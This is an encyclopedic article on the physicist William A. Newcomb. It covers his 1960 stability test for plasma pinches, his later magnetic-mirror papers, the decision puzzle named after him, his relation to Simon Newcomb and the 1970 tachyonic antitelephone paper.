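# William A. Newcomb: the plasma physicist behind Newcomb's problem

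## Newcomb's career and family

William A. Newcomb (1927–1999) was an American theoretical physicist who made his career at what is now the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in Livermore, California. He studied plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles, so that it conducts electricity and responds to magnetic fields. Plasma physicists know him for a method he published in 1960 for testing whether a current-carrying column of plasma is stable. Around the same time, he devised an unrelated puzzle about choice, which he never published but which made him known to philosophers.

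The puzzle is Newcomb's problem, also called Newcomb's paradox. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick explained its rules to readers of *Scientific American* in a guest contribution to Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). A player faces two boxes. Box 1 always holds $1,000, and Box 2 holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only Box 2 (one-boxing). Before the player chooses, a Being with an excellent record of predicting such choices predicts what the player will do. If it expects the player to take only Box 2, it puts $1 million there. If it expects the player to take both boxes or to choose randomly, for example by tossing a coin, it leaves Box 2 empty. The player knows all of this, and the Being knows that the player knows.

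Two reasonable arguments then lead to opposite choices. Suppose the Being is right with probability p, whichever choice the player makes. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000. If p is 0.9, these averages are $900,000 and $101,000, and one-boxing has the higher average for any p above 0.5005, barely better than guessing. But the Being has already acted. Whether or not the million is in Box 2, a player gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only Box 2. Wolpert and Benford (2010) used the same amounts in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, had worked with Newcomb at Livermore and often discussed the puzzle with him.

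### From Cornell to Livermore

There is little evidence about Newcomb's early career. A slide from a 2010 TU Delft lecture, *Newcomb's Problem of Free Will*, gives 1952 as the date of his doctorate from Cornell University. The lecturer credited Wikipedia, an earlier version of Wolpert and Benford's article and the website of one of Newcomb's students. None of these is a university record, so the date is only probable. The same slide gives the years of his birth and death, which are also only probable.

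There is better evidence that he was doing physics with a Cornell professor at the time. Sonoma State University's bibliography of Edwin Salpeter, an astrophysicist who taught at Cornell, includes "Mass Corrections to Hyperfine Structure", which Salpeter and Newcomb published in the *Physical Review* in 1952. That fits a doctorate in or near that year. Salpeter may have supervised it, though a joint paper doesn't prove this.

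The paper is about atomic physics, not plasma physics. In a hydrogen atom, the electron and proton each have spin and act as small magnets. The atom has slightly more energy when the two spins point the same way than when they point in opposite directions. This difference is the hyperfine structure of hydrogen's lowest energy level. When atoms drop from the higher energy to the lower, they emit the 21-centimetre radio waves that astronomers use to map hydrogen in the galaxy.

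The simplest calculation of the gap treats the proton as infinitely heavy and fixed. A real proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so the two particles move around a common centre. Allowing for this multiplies the predicted gap by (1 + m/M)⁻³, where m is the electron's mass and M the proton's, lowering it by about 0.16 per cent. Experimenters could measure the gap far more precisely than that, so theorists also had to work out smaller corrections that combine the proton's recoil with relativistic effects. Salpeter and Hans Bethe had published a relativistic equation for pairs of bound particles in 1951, a year before Salpeter's paper with Newcomb.

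The evidence for when Newcomb moved to Livermore is equally weak. The TU Delft slide gives 1955, and other biographical summaries qualify that year with "probably". He was certainly working on plasma by 1960, when he published his stability test.

### Magnetic mirrors and the later papers

Livermore's fusion theorists wanted to get energy by fusing light atomic nuclei, usually the heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel one another and fuse only when they collide at great speed, which in practice requires a plasma at about a hundred million degrees. The plasma also has to hold together long enough for the reactions to release as much energy as was used to heat it. Contact with a solid wall would cool it at once, so physicists confine it with magnetic fields. A charged particle circles around a magnetic field line while sliding freely along it, so the field keeps particles from escaping sideways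 but not from the ends.

One way around this is to bend the field lines into a ring, as in the doughnut-shaped tokamak. Livermore put much of its effort into magnetic mirrors, straight machines in which the field is weaker in the middle and stronger at either end. The strong regions turn most of the particles back.

The mechanism depends on two quantities that stay constant as a particle spirals towards an end. One is the particle's total energy, E. The other is its magnetic moment, μ, which is the energy of its circling motion divided by the field strength, B. The magnetic moment stays constant as long as the field changes little over a single turn of the spiral. Since the circling energy equals μB, it grows as the field grows, and the extra energy comes out of the particle's motion along the field line. Where μB equals E, the particle has no forward motion left and turns round.

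Particles that travel almost straight down the axis have too little circling energy for this to happen, so they escape. The mirror holds a particle when sin²θ is greater than B_min/B_max, where θ is the angle between the particle's velocity and the field line at the middle of the machine, and B_min/B_max is the ratio of the weakest field to the strongest. If the field is four times as strong at the ends as in the middle, the limiting angle is 30 degrees. In that case, if the particles start out moving in random directions, about 13 per cent of them escape straight away.

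The loss continues because collisions keep knocking more particles into the directions in which they can escape. The plasma in a mirror can also be unstable. In a simple mirror the field lines bulge outwards in the middle, and the field there weakens with distance from the axis, so the plasma can release energy by trading places with the field around it, either in ripples along its surface or by sliding sideways as a whole. Mirror theorists spent much of their time working out when this happens and how to prevent it.

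Newcomb's two long papers of 1973 and 1981 bear on that question. "Gyroscopic-quasielastic fluid systems" filled a hundred pages of the *Annals of Physics* in 1973. The title refers to two sorts of force. A quasielastic force is proportional to displacement, like the pull of a spring, although it may push a displaced body further away as well as back. A gyroscopic force depends on velocity and acts at right angles to the motion. It does no work, yet it can keep upright something that would otherwise fall, which is how a spinning top stays up. For a small displacement ξ, a system with both kinds of force obeys

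M ξ̈ + G ξ̇ + K ξ = 0,

where M stands for inertia, K for the quasielastic force and G for the gyroscopic one, and each dot means a rate of change in time. Without G the test of stability is simple: the system is stable if every displacement costs energy, and K alone settles whether it does. With G in the equation a system may have displacements that release energy and still not run away.

Theorists model plasma as a fluid of this kind when they account for the size of the circles in which its particles move. In a mirror machine, the size of these circles tends to stabilize the finer ripples but does much less to prevent the rigid sideways shift of the whole column, called the m = 1 mode. This shift is still a problem for designers of mirror machines. In *Wall stabilization of the rigid ballooning m=1 mode* (2022), Kotelnikov, Zeng, Prikhodko and colleagues studied the use of a wall around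 the plasma to suppress it, and they cited Newcomb's 1973 paper.

"Equilibrium and stability of collisionless systems in the paraxial limit" appeared in the *Journal of Plasma Physics* in 1981 and is about half as long. "Collisionless" means the particles collide too rarely to even out their motions. A mirror loses the particles that move mostly along the field, so those that remain exert more pressure across the field than along it, and a single number can't describe the pressure. "Paraxial" means the machine is long and thin, with field lines nearly parallel to the axis.

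The second assumption makes the problem manageable. To a first approximation, the forces across any slice of the machine balance when the sideways pressure of the plasma plus the pressure of the magnetic field inside it equals the pressure of the field just outside. A theorist can then ask which of these balanced states would survive a disturbance, without solving the full three-dimensional problem.

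Mirror physicists still use this approximation, and some still cite Newcomb's paper more than forty years later. *Stabilization of the m=1 mode in a long-thin mirror trap* (2022) and *Plasma Equilibrium in Diamagnetic Trap with Neutral Beam Injection* (2024) both cite it, and both are about the same kind of machine. A diamagnetic trap is an extreme case of the same balance, in which the plasma's pressure is high enough to push nearly all of the field out of its interior.

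### Teaching at Davis

Newcomb also taught as an adjunct professor in the University of California, Davis, Department of Applied Science in Livermore. The usual starting date, 1971, comes from later biographical summaries rather than a university document.

In the 1980s Newcomb chaired the dissertation committee of Bruce Boghosian, who took his doctorate in the department while working full-time in the laboratory's Magnetic Fusion Energy Division. In the acknowledgements of *Covariant Lagrangian Methods of Relativistic Plasma Theory*, Boghosian (1987) wrote that Newcomb, more than anyone else, "taught me how to think". He recalled their conversations on physics, mathematics, philosophy and jogging, and praised the precision of Newcomb's thinking and the clarity of his explanations. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, but Boghosian thanked dozens of people and wrote nothing quite like that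 about the others.

The dissertation is about charged particles that move at close to the speed of light. Boghosian separated each particle's motion along the magnetic field from its rapid circling, then averaged out the circling. He wrote on his website that he had done most of the thesis work with Allan Kaufman of Berkeley, although the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Bruce M. Boghosian* entry lists "William Adrian Newcomb" as first advisor and Kaufman as second. On the same website, he counted Kaufman as the physical side of his academic ancestry and Newcomb as the mathematical side.

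### The astronomer Simon Newcomb

Newcomb was related to Simon Newcomb (1835–1909), the most celebrated American astronomer of the nineteenth century, but published accounts disagree about how. In *Time and Timescape* (1993), Benford called him Simon's grandson, relying on a remark Newcomb had made over a beer more than twenty years earlier. Martin Gardner wrote that Newcomb's great-grandfather was Simon's brother, which would make Newcomb Simon's great-grandnephew. Gardner's July 1973 column, as he later reprinted it in a book, appears to be the earliest source for this version, which reference works now repeat. The family's dates support Gardner. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Newcomb, Simon*, the astronomer had three daughters. A summary of his census returns by users of the genealogy site WikiTree lists two daughters at home in 1870, aged five and one, and a third,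 aged eight, in 1880. Even the youngest would have been about 55 when William was born in 1927, so none of them can have been his mother, and he could have been Simon's grandson only through a son. Some accounts do list a son, but the summary shows no boy in either census, and Campbell's *Biographical Memoir Simon Newcomb*, written in 1916, mentions "three surviving daughters", which would fit a son who had died young. Simon was the eldest of seven children, and the 92 years between his birth and William's are ample for a younger brother and three further generations. Benford probably misremembered or misheard a more distant connection. Gardner did not name the brother. Campbell mentioned a brother called Thomas, but no evidence yet links him to William.

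## The 1960 test for the stability of a plasma column

Newcomb published his stability test in "Hydromagnetic Stability of a Diffuse Linear Pinch" (*Annals of Physics*, 1960). Allan Kaufman, later Boghosian's other adviser, read the manuscript critically, according to *MHD Memes* (Dewar, Mills and Hole, 2008), a tribute to Kaufman on his 80th birthday.

### Pinches, bulges and kinks

When an electric current runs along a column of plasma, it produces a magnetic field that circles the column and squeezes the plasma inwards. Physicists call such a column a pinch. "Linear" in Newcomb's title means the column is straight. "Diffuse" means the current and pressure vary smoothly across it, whereas in some simpler models all the current flows in a thin outer skin.

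Let r be the distance from the axis, p the plasma pressure, B_θ the field that circles the axis and B_z any additional field along it. In units that absorb the usual constants, the forces balance when

d/dr [p + ½(B_θ² + B_z²)] + B_θ²/r = 0.

The expression in brackets is the combined pressure of the plasma and the field. The last term is the inward pull of the circling field lines, which act like stretched hoops. In one simple solution, which Bian (2026) used as an example in *From linear to nonlinear instabilities with application to plasma columns*, the current density is the same everywhere. Then p = c²(1 − r²/a²) and B_θ = cr/a, where a is the radius of the column and c sets the strength of the field.

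A balanced column can still be unstable, like a pencil standing on its point. If the column narrows slightly at one place, the same current produces a stronger field at the surface there, which squeezes the column further while the plasma bulges out on either side. This is called the sausage instability. If the column bends instead, the circling field lines crowd together on the inside of the bend and spread apart on the outside, which pushes the bend further out. This is called the kink instability. A field along the axis resists both, because narrowing the column compresses that field and bending the column stretches it.

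### The energy principle

Newcomb used ideal magnetohydrodynamics (MHD), which treats the plasma as a single fluid with no electrical resistance. In such a fluid, the magnetic field lines move with the plasma. A small shift in each part of the plasma determines the new positions of the field lines, the new pressures, and the change in potential energy, W.

In 1958 Bernstein, Frieman, Kruskal and Kulsrud published the energy principle, a rule for using this energy. *Stability of compressible reduced magnetohydrodynamic equilibria* (2013) defines an equilibrium as stable under this principle if and only if W is positive or zero for every allowed displacement. If even one displacement lowers the potential energy, the plasma can turn the difference into motion, and the disturbance grows.

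Checking every displacement individually is impossible, because a displacement can have any size and direction at each point in the column. Newcomb reduced the problem to one differential equation for a function of r, the distance from the column's axis.

### From every displacement to one equation

The undisturbed column looks the same from every angle θ and at every height z, so any displacement can be split into waves proportional to exp[i(mθ + kz)]. The whole number m counts the crests around the column, and k is 2π divided by the wavelength along it. Sausages have m = 0, kinks have m = 1, and m = 2 flattens the column's cross-section into an ellipse. When neither m nor k is zero, the crests wind around the column in a helix. The energies of different waves add up, so each pair of m and k can be tested separately.

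For each pair, Newcomb took the radial part of the displacement, ξ(r), as given and chose the other two parts to make W as small as possible. Those parts enter the energy without any derivatives in r, so this step is only algebra. It leaves an integral that Gaur, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *Microstability of β ∼ 1 tokamak equilibria*, write as

W = (π/2) ∫ [f (dξ/dr)² + gξ²] dr.

The two coefficients depend on the undisturbed column and on m and k. Dewar and colleagues give them in full:

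f = r(krB_z + mB_θ)² / (k²r² + m²)

g = [2k²r² / (k²r² + m²)] dp/dr + (krB_z + mB_θ)²(k²r² + m² − 1) / [r(k²r² + m²)] + 2k²r(k²r²B_z² − m²B_θ²) / (k²r² + m²)²

Since f is never negative, variation of the displacement with radius either raises the energy or leaves it unchanged. But g can be negative. Its first term is negative wherever the pressure falls with distance from the axis, as it must somewhere in a confined plasma.

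If some ξ makes W as small as possible, then adding a tiny amount of any other function must leave W unchanged to first order. Integrating by parts turns this condition into the Newcomb equation,

(fξ′)′ − gξ = 0,

where a prime means a derivative with respect to r.

Newcomb's theorem relates the column's stability to the zeros of solutions to the equation for ξ. If f is never zero in an interval from r₁ to r₂, and a solution with ξ = 0 at r₁ returns to zero at some r₀ before r₂, then some displacement makes W negative and the column is unstable.

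Multiplying the equation by ξ and integrating shows that a solution has W = 0 over any interval if it vanishes at both ends. A displacement that follows the solution from r₁ to r₀ and stays at zero from r₀ to r₂ therefore has a total W of zero, but it has a sharp corner at r₀. Rounding off the corner slightly makes W negative.

The converse also holds. If a solution u stays positive all the way across, any displacement ξ that vanishes at both ends equals hu for some function h. The energy is then (π/2) ∫ f u²(h′)² dr, which can't be negative.

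As a simple example of the theorem, let f = 1 and g = −4, with x in place of r. The equation becomes ξ″ + 4ξ = 0, and the solution that starts at zero is sin 2x, which returns to zero at x = π/2, or about 1.57. An interval of length 1 should be stable because it ends before that point, while one of length 2 should be unstable.

Calculating the energy confirms both results. For the half sine wave sin(πx/L) on an interval of length L, the integral of (ξ′)² − 4ξ² is (L/2)(π²/L² − 4), which is about +2.93 for L = 1 and −1.53 for L = 2. The negative value proves instability for L = 2. One positive value doesn't usually prove stability, but it does for L = 1 because any other displacement that vanishes at the ends is a sum of this half wave and shorter sine waves, which have more energy at the same amplitude because their slopes are steeper.

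### Where the equation breaks down

In a real column f can vanish at some radius, because krB_z + mB_θ can be zero there. At such a singular radius the crests of the wave run along the helical field lines, so the wave can displace the lines without bending them, and the field resists it least. The Newcomb equation also loses its highest derivative there, and the theorem no longer applies across that radius.

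Let x now be the distance from the singular radius. Near this radius, f grows as x² while g hardly changes. Dewar and colleagues therefore studied the model f = x², g = μ² − ¼. Trying a solution of the form ξ = xˢ gives s(s + 1) = μ² − ¼, so s = −½ ± μ. In a real column, μ is ½√(1 + 8g/f″), with g and f″ evaluated at the singular radius.

If g is less than −¼ in the model, μ is imaginary and can be written as iν. The solutions are then |x|^(−1/2) cos(ν ln|x| + constant). They cross zero infinitely often as x approaches zero, because ln|x| goes to minus infinity. For ν = 1, each zero is about 23 times closer to the singular radius than the one before. A solution that starts from any of these zeros soon reaches another, so by the theorem the column is unstable, regardless of conditions elsewhere in the plasma.

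Putting the formulas for f and g into the condition that μ is not imaginary gives

rB_z²(q′/q)² + 8 dp/dr ≥ 0,

where q is proportional to rB_z/B_θ and measures the pitch of the helical field lines. This is Suydam's criterion, named after the Los Alamos physicist Bergen Suydam. Its first term is large when the pitch changes quickly with radius. A wave lined up with the field at one radius is then out of line a short way off, where it has to bend the field. If the pitch didn't change at all, any outward fall in pressure would break the rule.

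### The complete test

Suydam's criterion is necessary but not sufficient for stability, because it rules out only disturbances concentrated near a singular radius. To test the rest of the column, Newcomb had to decide what happens to a solution that reaches such a radius.

When μ is real and positive, the two solutions near a singular radius are |x|^(−1/2−μ), which Newcomb called the large solution, and |x|^(−1/2+μ), which he called the small one. The large solution would have infinite kinetic energy, so ideal MHD excludes it. Newcomb also pointed out that a solution can't in general be continued past a singular radius. The plasma on one side can therefore move independently of the plasma on the other.

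Dewar and colleagues found this hard to explain to newcomers, so they replaced x² in the model with x² + δ². The small added term represents the inertia of a slowly growing disturbance. The solutions then connect across x = 0, but the part that crosses shrinks as δ^(2μ) and disappears at the border of stability, where the growth rate is zero.

Newcomb accordingly cut the column at its singular radii and tested each piece separately. For a column that fills the space inside a rigid, perfectly conducting wall, the test for one pair of m and k goes as follows:

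1. Find every singular radius and check Suydam's criterion there. If it fails at any of them, the column is unstable.
2. In each piece, start at the inner end with the small solution, or at the axis with the solution that stays finite, and follow it outwards. If it reaches zero before the outer end of the piece, the column is unstable.

The column is stable against that wave if it passes both steps. If there is a vacuum between the plasma and the wall, the plasma's surface can move, and the sum must also include the energy of the field in the vacuum.

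There are still infinitely many waves, but the formulas for f and g show that most don't need to be tested. If m and k grow in proportion, f stays the same and only one term of g changes, increasing as m². So among waves with the same ratio of k to m, the m = 1 wave is the least stable. For m = 0, g increases with k², so very long waves are the least stable. It is therefore enough to test m = 1 for every k, and m = 0 as k approaches zero.

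In a Z pinch, which has no field along its axis, f approaches zero for very short waves and g approaches 2 dp/dr + m²B_θ²/r. Stability therefore requires −r dp/dr ≤ m²B_θ²/2 at every radius. Crews and Turner (2026) give the same condition for m ≥ 1 in *On the ideal magnetohydrodynamic stability of the sheared-flow Z pinch*. For m = 1, force balance reduces the condition to rB_θ² decreasing outwards everywhere. But rB_θ² is zero on the axis and positive outside it, so it must rise somewhere, and every static Z pinch with plasma on its axis is unstable to the kink. In Bian's uniform-current column, the left side of the stability condition for m = 1 is four times the right side at every radius.

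Sausages in a Z pinch need a separate calculation, because f is zero everywhere when m and B_z are both zero. In the general case, sliding along the field lines can keep the plasma from being compressed. This is impossible for a sausage in a purely circling field, and the work of compression helps to stabilise the column. Crews and Turner give the condition for stability as −d ln p/d ln r ≤ 4γ/(2 + γβ), where γ is the ratio of specific heats, usually 5/3, and β is the plasma pressure divided by the magnetic pressure. A column can meet this condition if its current is spread out enough. The Bennett profile, a standard model in which the pressure is proportional to 1/(1 + r²/b²)² with width b, fails because it is slightly too concentrated.

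### What the test leaves out

Newcomb's test shows whether a small disturbance will grow, but not how fast it grows or how it ends. In 2026, Bian addressed part of the question of how it ends for two kinds of pinch. Bian proved that, under some conditions on the pinch's smoothness and pressure, a disturbance that grows in the simplified equations for small displacements also leads to a large departure in the full equations.

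Real plasma has some electrical resistance, which lets field lines break and rejoin. A column that is stable in ideal MHD can then develop slower instabilities around its singular radii. Theorists who study these instabilities need the large solutions that Newcomb discarded, because they have to match those solutions to a thin resistive layer.

The test also requires the plasma to be at rest before the disturbance. In a static column, a disturbance either oscillates or grows steadily, and W = 0 marks the border between the two. In a moving plasma, a disturbance can oscillate and grow at once, and the border may not be at W = 0. *Hamiltonian Magnetohydrodynamics* (2013) derives a generalised Newcomb equation for symmetrical plasmas with flow. Meeting the resulting condition guarantees stability, but a plasma that fails it may also be stable.

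In the ZaP experiment, a Z pinch, the plasma flows along the axis at different speeds at different radii. It stayed stable for more than 700 Alfvén times (one Alfvén time is roughly how long a magnetic wave takes to cross the column's radius), although a static pinch of that kind should have kinked. Crews and Turner, working at the fusion company Zap Energy, found that flow can suppress the kink in ideal MHD only at about the speed of the magnetic waves, and that flow this fast causes other instabilities. They concluded that the stability of such pinches depends on effects outside ideal MHD, such as the size of the particles' orbits.

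### From the cylinder to the tokamak

Newcomb's column was straight, while most fusion research uses the doughnut-shaped tokamak. His theorem still applies to some tokamak problems because it depends on the form of the equation, not on what r stands for. Gaur and colleagues applied it to ballooning modes, in which plasma bulges outwards on the outer side of the ring. Their equation runs along a field line instead of outwards from an axis, but the same rule about zeros applies. They wanted to know whether a tokamak could run with plasma pressure about equal to magnetic pressure, far above the usual level, because fusion power per unit volume rises as the square of the ratio of the two. They used the test to find stable cases at low and high pressure, then studied smaller-scale turbulence in them.

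The extension is harder for disturbances of the whole ring. A tokamak's field is stronger on the inside of the ring than on the outside, so waves with different m no longer have separate energies. The computer code DCON, short for "direct criterion of Newcomb", handles many values of m together by using matrices in place of f and g. *Investigation of Tearing Mode Stability Near Ideal Stability Boundaries Via Asymptotic Matching* (2025) describes its two tests. The first holds the plasma's edge still. DCON works outwards from the centre, computing a matrix for the energy of the plasma inside each surface, and looks for a surface where the determinant of the matrix's inverse is zero. In a cylinder with a single m, that inverse is proportional to ξ/(fξ′), which is zero exactly where ξ returns to zero. The second test lets the edge move and adds the energy of the vacuum field. A negative eigenvalue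 of the total energy matrix means the plasma is unstable.

Recent work on straight pinches mostly uses the Hain–Lüst equation, which Kurt Hain and Reimar Lüst published in 1958. It keeps the frequency of the disturbance, ω, so it gives growth rates as well as the stability boundary. Newcomb's equation is its zero-frequency case. In the version that Bian uses, the unknown is χ = rξ. Setting ω to zero makes the leading coefficient f/r², and the remaining terms reduce to Newcomb's g using force balance. Because ω appears throughout the coefficients, the Hain–Lüst equation has no equally simple rule about counting zeros.

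Squire, Hill and Huckle (2026), in *Global self-organisation via driven interchange turbulence in a hard-core Z-pinch*, used the Hain–Lüst equation to check a simulation of a pinch with a solid, current-carrying central rod. At their standard resolution, the simulated sausage instabilities grew at rates within 2.4 per cent of the prediction. The rod keeps plasma off the axis, so the kink (m = 1) instability is no longer inevitable. For the pressure profile they expected, the short-wave condition put the kink's stability limit at β = 0.4. In their three-dimensional simulations, the kink appeared at about β = 0.5 and emptied the core of plasma.

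### The 1962 criteria

In 1962 Newcomb turned to rotating, magnetised fluids, using a Hamiltonian formulation, which derives the fluid's motion from its total energy. In *Hamiltonian Magnetohydrodynamics* (2018), Andreussi, Morrison and Pegoraro credit him with showing that ideal magnetohydrodynamics has this form when the equations follow each bit of fluid. He obtained one stability criterion for a magnetic field that only circles the axis and another for a weak field that only runs along it, but none for the two combined.

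Christodoulou, Contopoulos and Kazanas, in *Interchange Method in Compressible Magnetized Couette Flow*, reached the same criteria more simply. They imagined two neighbouring rings of fluid with equal volumes swapping places and asked whether the swap raised or lowered the energy. Their method also covered the combined case. In an earlier paper they had reported that Newcomb missed a term, but they withdrew the claim because the mistake was their own. Their new results matched his equations exactly.

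Christodoulou and colleagues mainly made the older criterion clearer. Tserkovnikov had found that criterion in 1960, and Newcomb confirmed it. For a fluid at rest with uniform entropy and a magnetic field that only circles the axis, it is d ln B_θ/d ln r ≤ (γp − B_θ²)/(γp + B_θ²). Christodoulou and colleagues showed that this is the same as requiring that the magnitude of B_θ/(ρr), where ρ is the density, not increase outwards. That quantity is the magnetic flux per unit mass, which stays constant as a ring of fluid moves.

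They also settled an older disagreement. In 1961 Newcomb had criticised Tserkovnikov's stability criterion for a layer of plasma held up against gravity by a horizontal magnetic field. Tserkovnikov required the density to fall with height at a rate of at least ρ²|g_z|/(γp + B²), where g_z is the acceleration due to gravity. Newcomb's limit had only γp in the denominator, which made it steeper, by a factor of two when B² equals γp. The limits differed because Tserkovnikov had considered disturbances that were uniform along the field, while Newcomb allowed them to vary along it, however gradually, so that plasma could drain along the field lines from the raised parts to the lowered ones.

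## The 1970 argument against sending messages into the past

In July 1970 *Physical Review D* published *The Tachyonic Antitelephone*, a three-page paper on relativity that Newcomb wrote with Gregory Benford and David Book, both then at Livermore. The three argued that anyone who could send controlled signals faster than light could also send them into the past, and that this leads to a contradiction.

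### Particles faster than light

A tachyon is a hypothetical particle that always travels faster than light. Relativity rules out accelerating an ordinary particle to the speed of light, c, because its energy, mc²/√(1 − u²/c²), grows without limit as its speed u approaches c. Above c the square root is imaginary, but in the 1960s Olexa-Myron Bilaniuk and George Sudarshan pointed out that the energy is real if the rest mass m is imaginary too. Nobody could measure this rest mass directly, because the particle is never at rest. It would gain speed as it lost energy, and slowing it to c would take infinite energy.

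By 1969 several groups had looked for tachyons and found none. One group planned to fire gamma rays at a lead target and look for tachyons coming out. There is still no evidence for them. Damski (2025), in *Lorentz transformations in 1+1 dimensional spacetime*, gives this lack of evidence and the threat to causality as two reasons why physicists remain wary of tachyons.

### A reply that arrives before its question

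Richard Tolman had described that threat in 1917. Take speeds as fractions or multiples of the speed of light, and suppose that a signal travels at speed a and takes a time Δt to arrive. For an observer moving the same way at speed v, it takes

Δt′ = Δt(1 − av)/√(1 − v²).

If the signal is slower than light, av is always less than 1 and both observers agree that it left before it arrived. If it is faster than light, av can be greater than 1, in which case the second observer finds that the signal arrived before it left. Nobody can learn about their own future from one such signal, but they can from a signal and a reply.

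Benford recalled that the 1970 paper had no equations, so the numbers here are illustrative and not taken from it. B passes A at 0.8 times the speed of light, and both set their clocks to zero as they pass.

1. When A's clock reads 60 minutes, A sends a signal after B at four times the speed of light. By A's reckoning B has a lead of 48 light-minutes, and the signal closes it at 3.2 light-minutes per minute. It catches B 15 minutes later, at 75 minutes.
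2. B's clock runs slow by a factor of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so it reads 45 minutes when the signal arrives.
3. B answers at once, at four times the speed of light in B's own frame. By B's reckoning A is 36 light-minutes away and receding at 0.8, so the reply takes 11.25 minutes and arrives at 56.25 minutes.
4. By B's reckoning it is A's clock that runs slow. It reads 0.6 × 56.25 = 33.75 minutes when the reply gets there.

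A has the answer 26.25 minutes before asking the question. If A sends at time T and both signals have speed a, the general formula is

reply time = T(1 − v²)/(1 − v/a)².

The reply comes before the question when a is greater than v/(1 − √(1 − v²)). The signals must travel faster than twice the speed of light if v = 0.8, and faster than about 20 times the speed of light if v = 0.1. Apart from the existence of the signals, the calculation assumes only that B's transmitter works for B exactly as A's works for A, which the principle of relativity leads one to expect.

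### The reinterpretation principle

Bilaniuk, Deshpande and Sudarshan had proposed a solution in 1962. When an observer's motion reverses the order of a tachyon's departure and arrival, it also makes the tachyon's energy negative, because the time between the two events and the energy are both multiplied by (1 − av)/√(1 − v²). So a tachyon that travels backward in time always has negative energy. Under their reinterpretation principle, the observer can redescribe it as an antiparticle with positive energy that travels forward in time in the opposite direction, with emission and absorption swapped.

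*Relativity 4-ever?* (2021) applies the principle to a loop like the one above. By A's reckoning, B's reply leaves at 75 minutes and arrives at 33.75. A can instead say that nothing has gone back in time. On this account, A's apparatus emitted an antitachyon at 33.75 minutes and a tachyon at 60, and the two met at B at 75 minutes and annihilated each other.

Bilaniuk and Sudarshan put their case to a wider audience in *Physics Today* in May 1969. In December the magazine printed five letters about their article, including one from Newcomb, along with their reply, under the title *More About Tachyons* (1969). The note on contributors says that Newcomb had a BA and a PhD from Cornell and had worked at Project Matterhorn, an early fusion programme in Princeton. His one-paragraph letter was about electrically charged tachyons, which Bilaniuk and Sudarshan expected to radiate away all their energy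 and end up moving infinitely fast. Newcomb pointed out that a speed that is infinite for one observer is finite for another, and asked how that could fit with relativity. Bilaniuk and Sudarshan conceded that the end state depended on the observer. They said the same events would look in another frame like a tachyon and an antitachyon colliding and annihilating. Observers can describe events differently as long as the laws are the same for all of them.

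### Who wrote Hamlet?

Newcomb and his co-authors thought observers could disagree about which way a tachyon message went, but not about who wrote it. They imagined Shakespeare typing out *Hamlet* on a tachyon transmitter and Francis Bacon receiving it at an earlier time. An observer may insist that every particle went from Bacon to Shakespeare, but "no amount of reinterpretation will make Bacon the author of Hamlet", they wrote, because Shakespeare controls what the message contains. He could sign it, and the signature would be the same in every reference frame.

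They added that people can often tell causes from effects without knowing which came first. Anyone can work out that a switch controls a lamp, even though the delay is too short to notice. A single tachyon may offer no clue about which event is the cause, so reinterpretation looks plausible in that case, but a long message that somebody has composed does offer one.

"The Tachyonic Antitelephone" also describes a machine for sending such messages. It uses equipment that experimenters already assumed they could build: a tachyon source whose output they could vary, and a detector that responded to the variations. A row of these sources, each with a small computer holding the message, is mounted on a fast conveyor belt, and a row of detectors is mounted on a similar belt at the other end. Moving the belts changes the speed of the tachyons as measured in the laboratory. If the sources emit tachyons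 at four times the speed of light, a belt carrying the sources away from the receiver at more than a quarter of the speed of light makes the signal run backward in laboratory time. Two experimenters can then send messages into each other's past while staying still and far apart.

Suppose each message arrives an hour before it is sent. A agrees to send one at three o'clock if and only if none has come at one o'clock. B agrees to answer immediately any message that comes at two, so the answer reaches A at one. If A sends the message, the answer has already come, so A doesn't send it. If A doesn't send it, no answer comes, so A does.

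### What the argument leaves open

The contradiction arises only if people can control tachyons at one end and read them at the other. Benford and colleagues said there is no paradox in a steady beam that carries no message, or in tachyons that for some reason cannot carry signals. They concluded that experiments with a controllable source and a working detector could only fail, "unless some truly radical solution" turned up. Bilaniuk and Sudarshan saw room for other experiments. One planned search would have looked for protons leaving a collision at 120 degrees, when ordinary reactions of that kind allow at most 90. Such protons would reveal a tachyon without anyone having to detect the tachyon itself, so the experiment would not involve a signal.

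The contradiction also requires that A and B be able to keep their agreement. If something always stopped them, such as a transmitter that jammed whenever its message would cause a contradiction, messages could reach the past and history would still be consistent. The physicist Bryce DeWitt listed a similar possibility in his December 1969 letter: the receiver's memory is always erased in time to prevent the contradiction. His two other ways to avoid it were that tachyons exist only as virtual particles, which nobody can send anywhere, and that some preferred frame limits who can emit and absorb them.

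Bilaniuk and Sudarshan argued for a preferred frame. They answered the antitelephone by name seven months before the antitelephone paper appeared in print, because Livermore had issued it as a report earlier in 1969. They supposed that in one frame hardly any tachyons arrive from deep space. If A is at rest in that frame, B cannot send tachyons back towards A at more than 1/0.8, or 1.25, times the speed of light, because A would see them as tachyons arriving from space and travelling towards B. B therefore cannot reply at four times the speed of light. Bilaniuk and Sudarshan compared this frame to the one in which the cosmic background radiation looks the same in all directions, which physicists accept without giving up relativity.

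A preferred frame removes the paradox. *Faster-than-c signals, special relativity, and causality* makes the same point about tachyons whose speed is fixed relative to one frame. If both signals in the example travel at four times the speed of light in A's frame, the reply reaches A at 90 minutes. But B's transmitter then doesn't work for B the way A's works for A, and whether that breaks the principle of relativity depends on how one states the principle.

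### Later replies

Recami (1995), in *The Tolman "Antitelephone" Paradox*, defended reinterpretation without a preferred frame. He objected that the story combines A's description of the first signal with B's description of the second. B absorbs the first tachyon in B's frame only if av is less than 1. In the example it is 3.2, so B finds that B's apparatus emitted something at 45 minutes, and B has received no question to answer. If the first signal is slow enough for B to receive it, the reply always comes after the question.

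This works when there are only two bodies, but DeWitt's letter had already described a version with four. A sends the first signal to a companion at rest relative to A, who passes it on by ordinary light to B, who is flying past. B sends the reply to a second companion, at rest relative to B, who passes it to A while flying past. The sender and receiver of each tachyon signal share a frame, so they agree which of them is sending. Both legs meet Recami's condition, and with the speeds used above, A still gets the reply at 33.75 minutes. The conveyor belts have the same effect, since the sources and detectors for any one message move at the same velocity.

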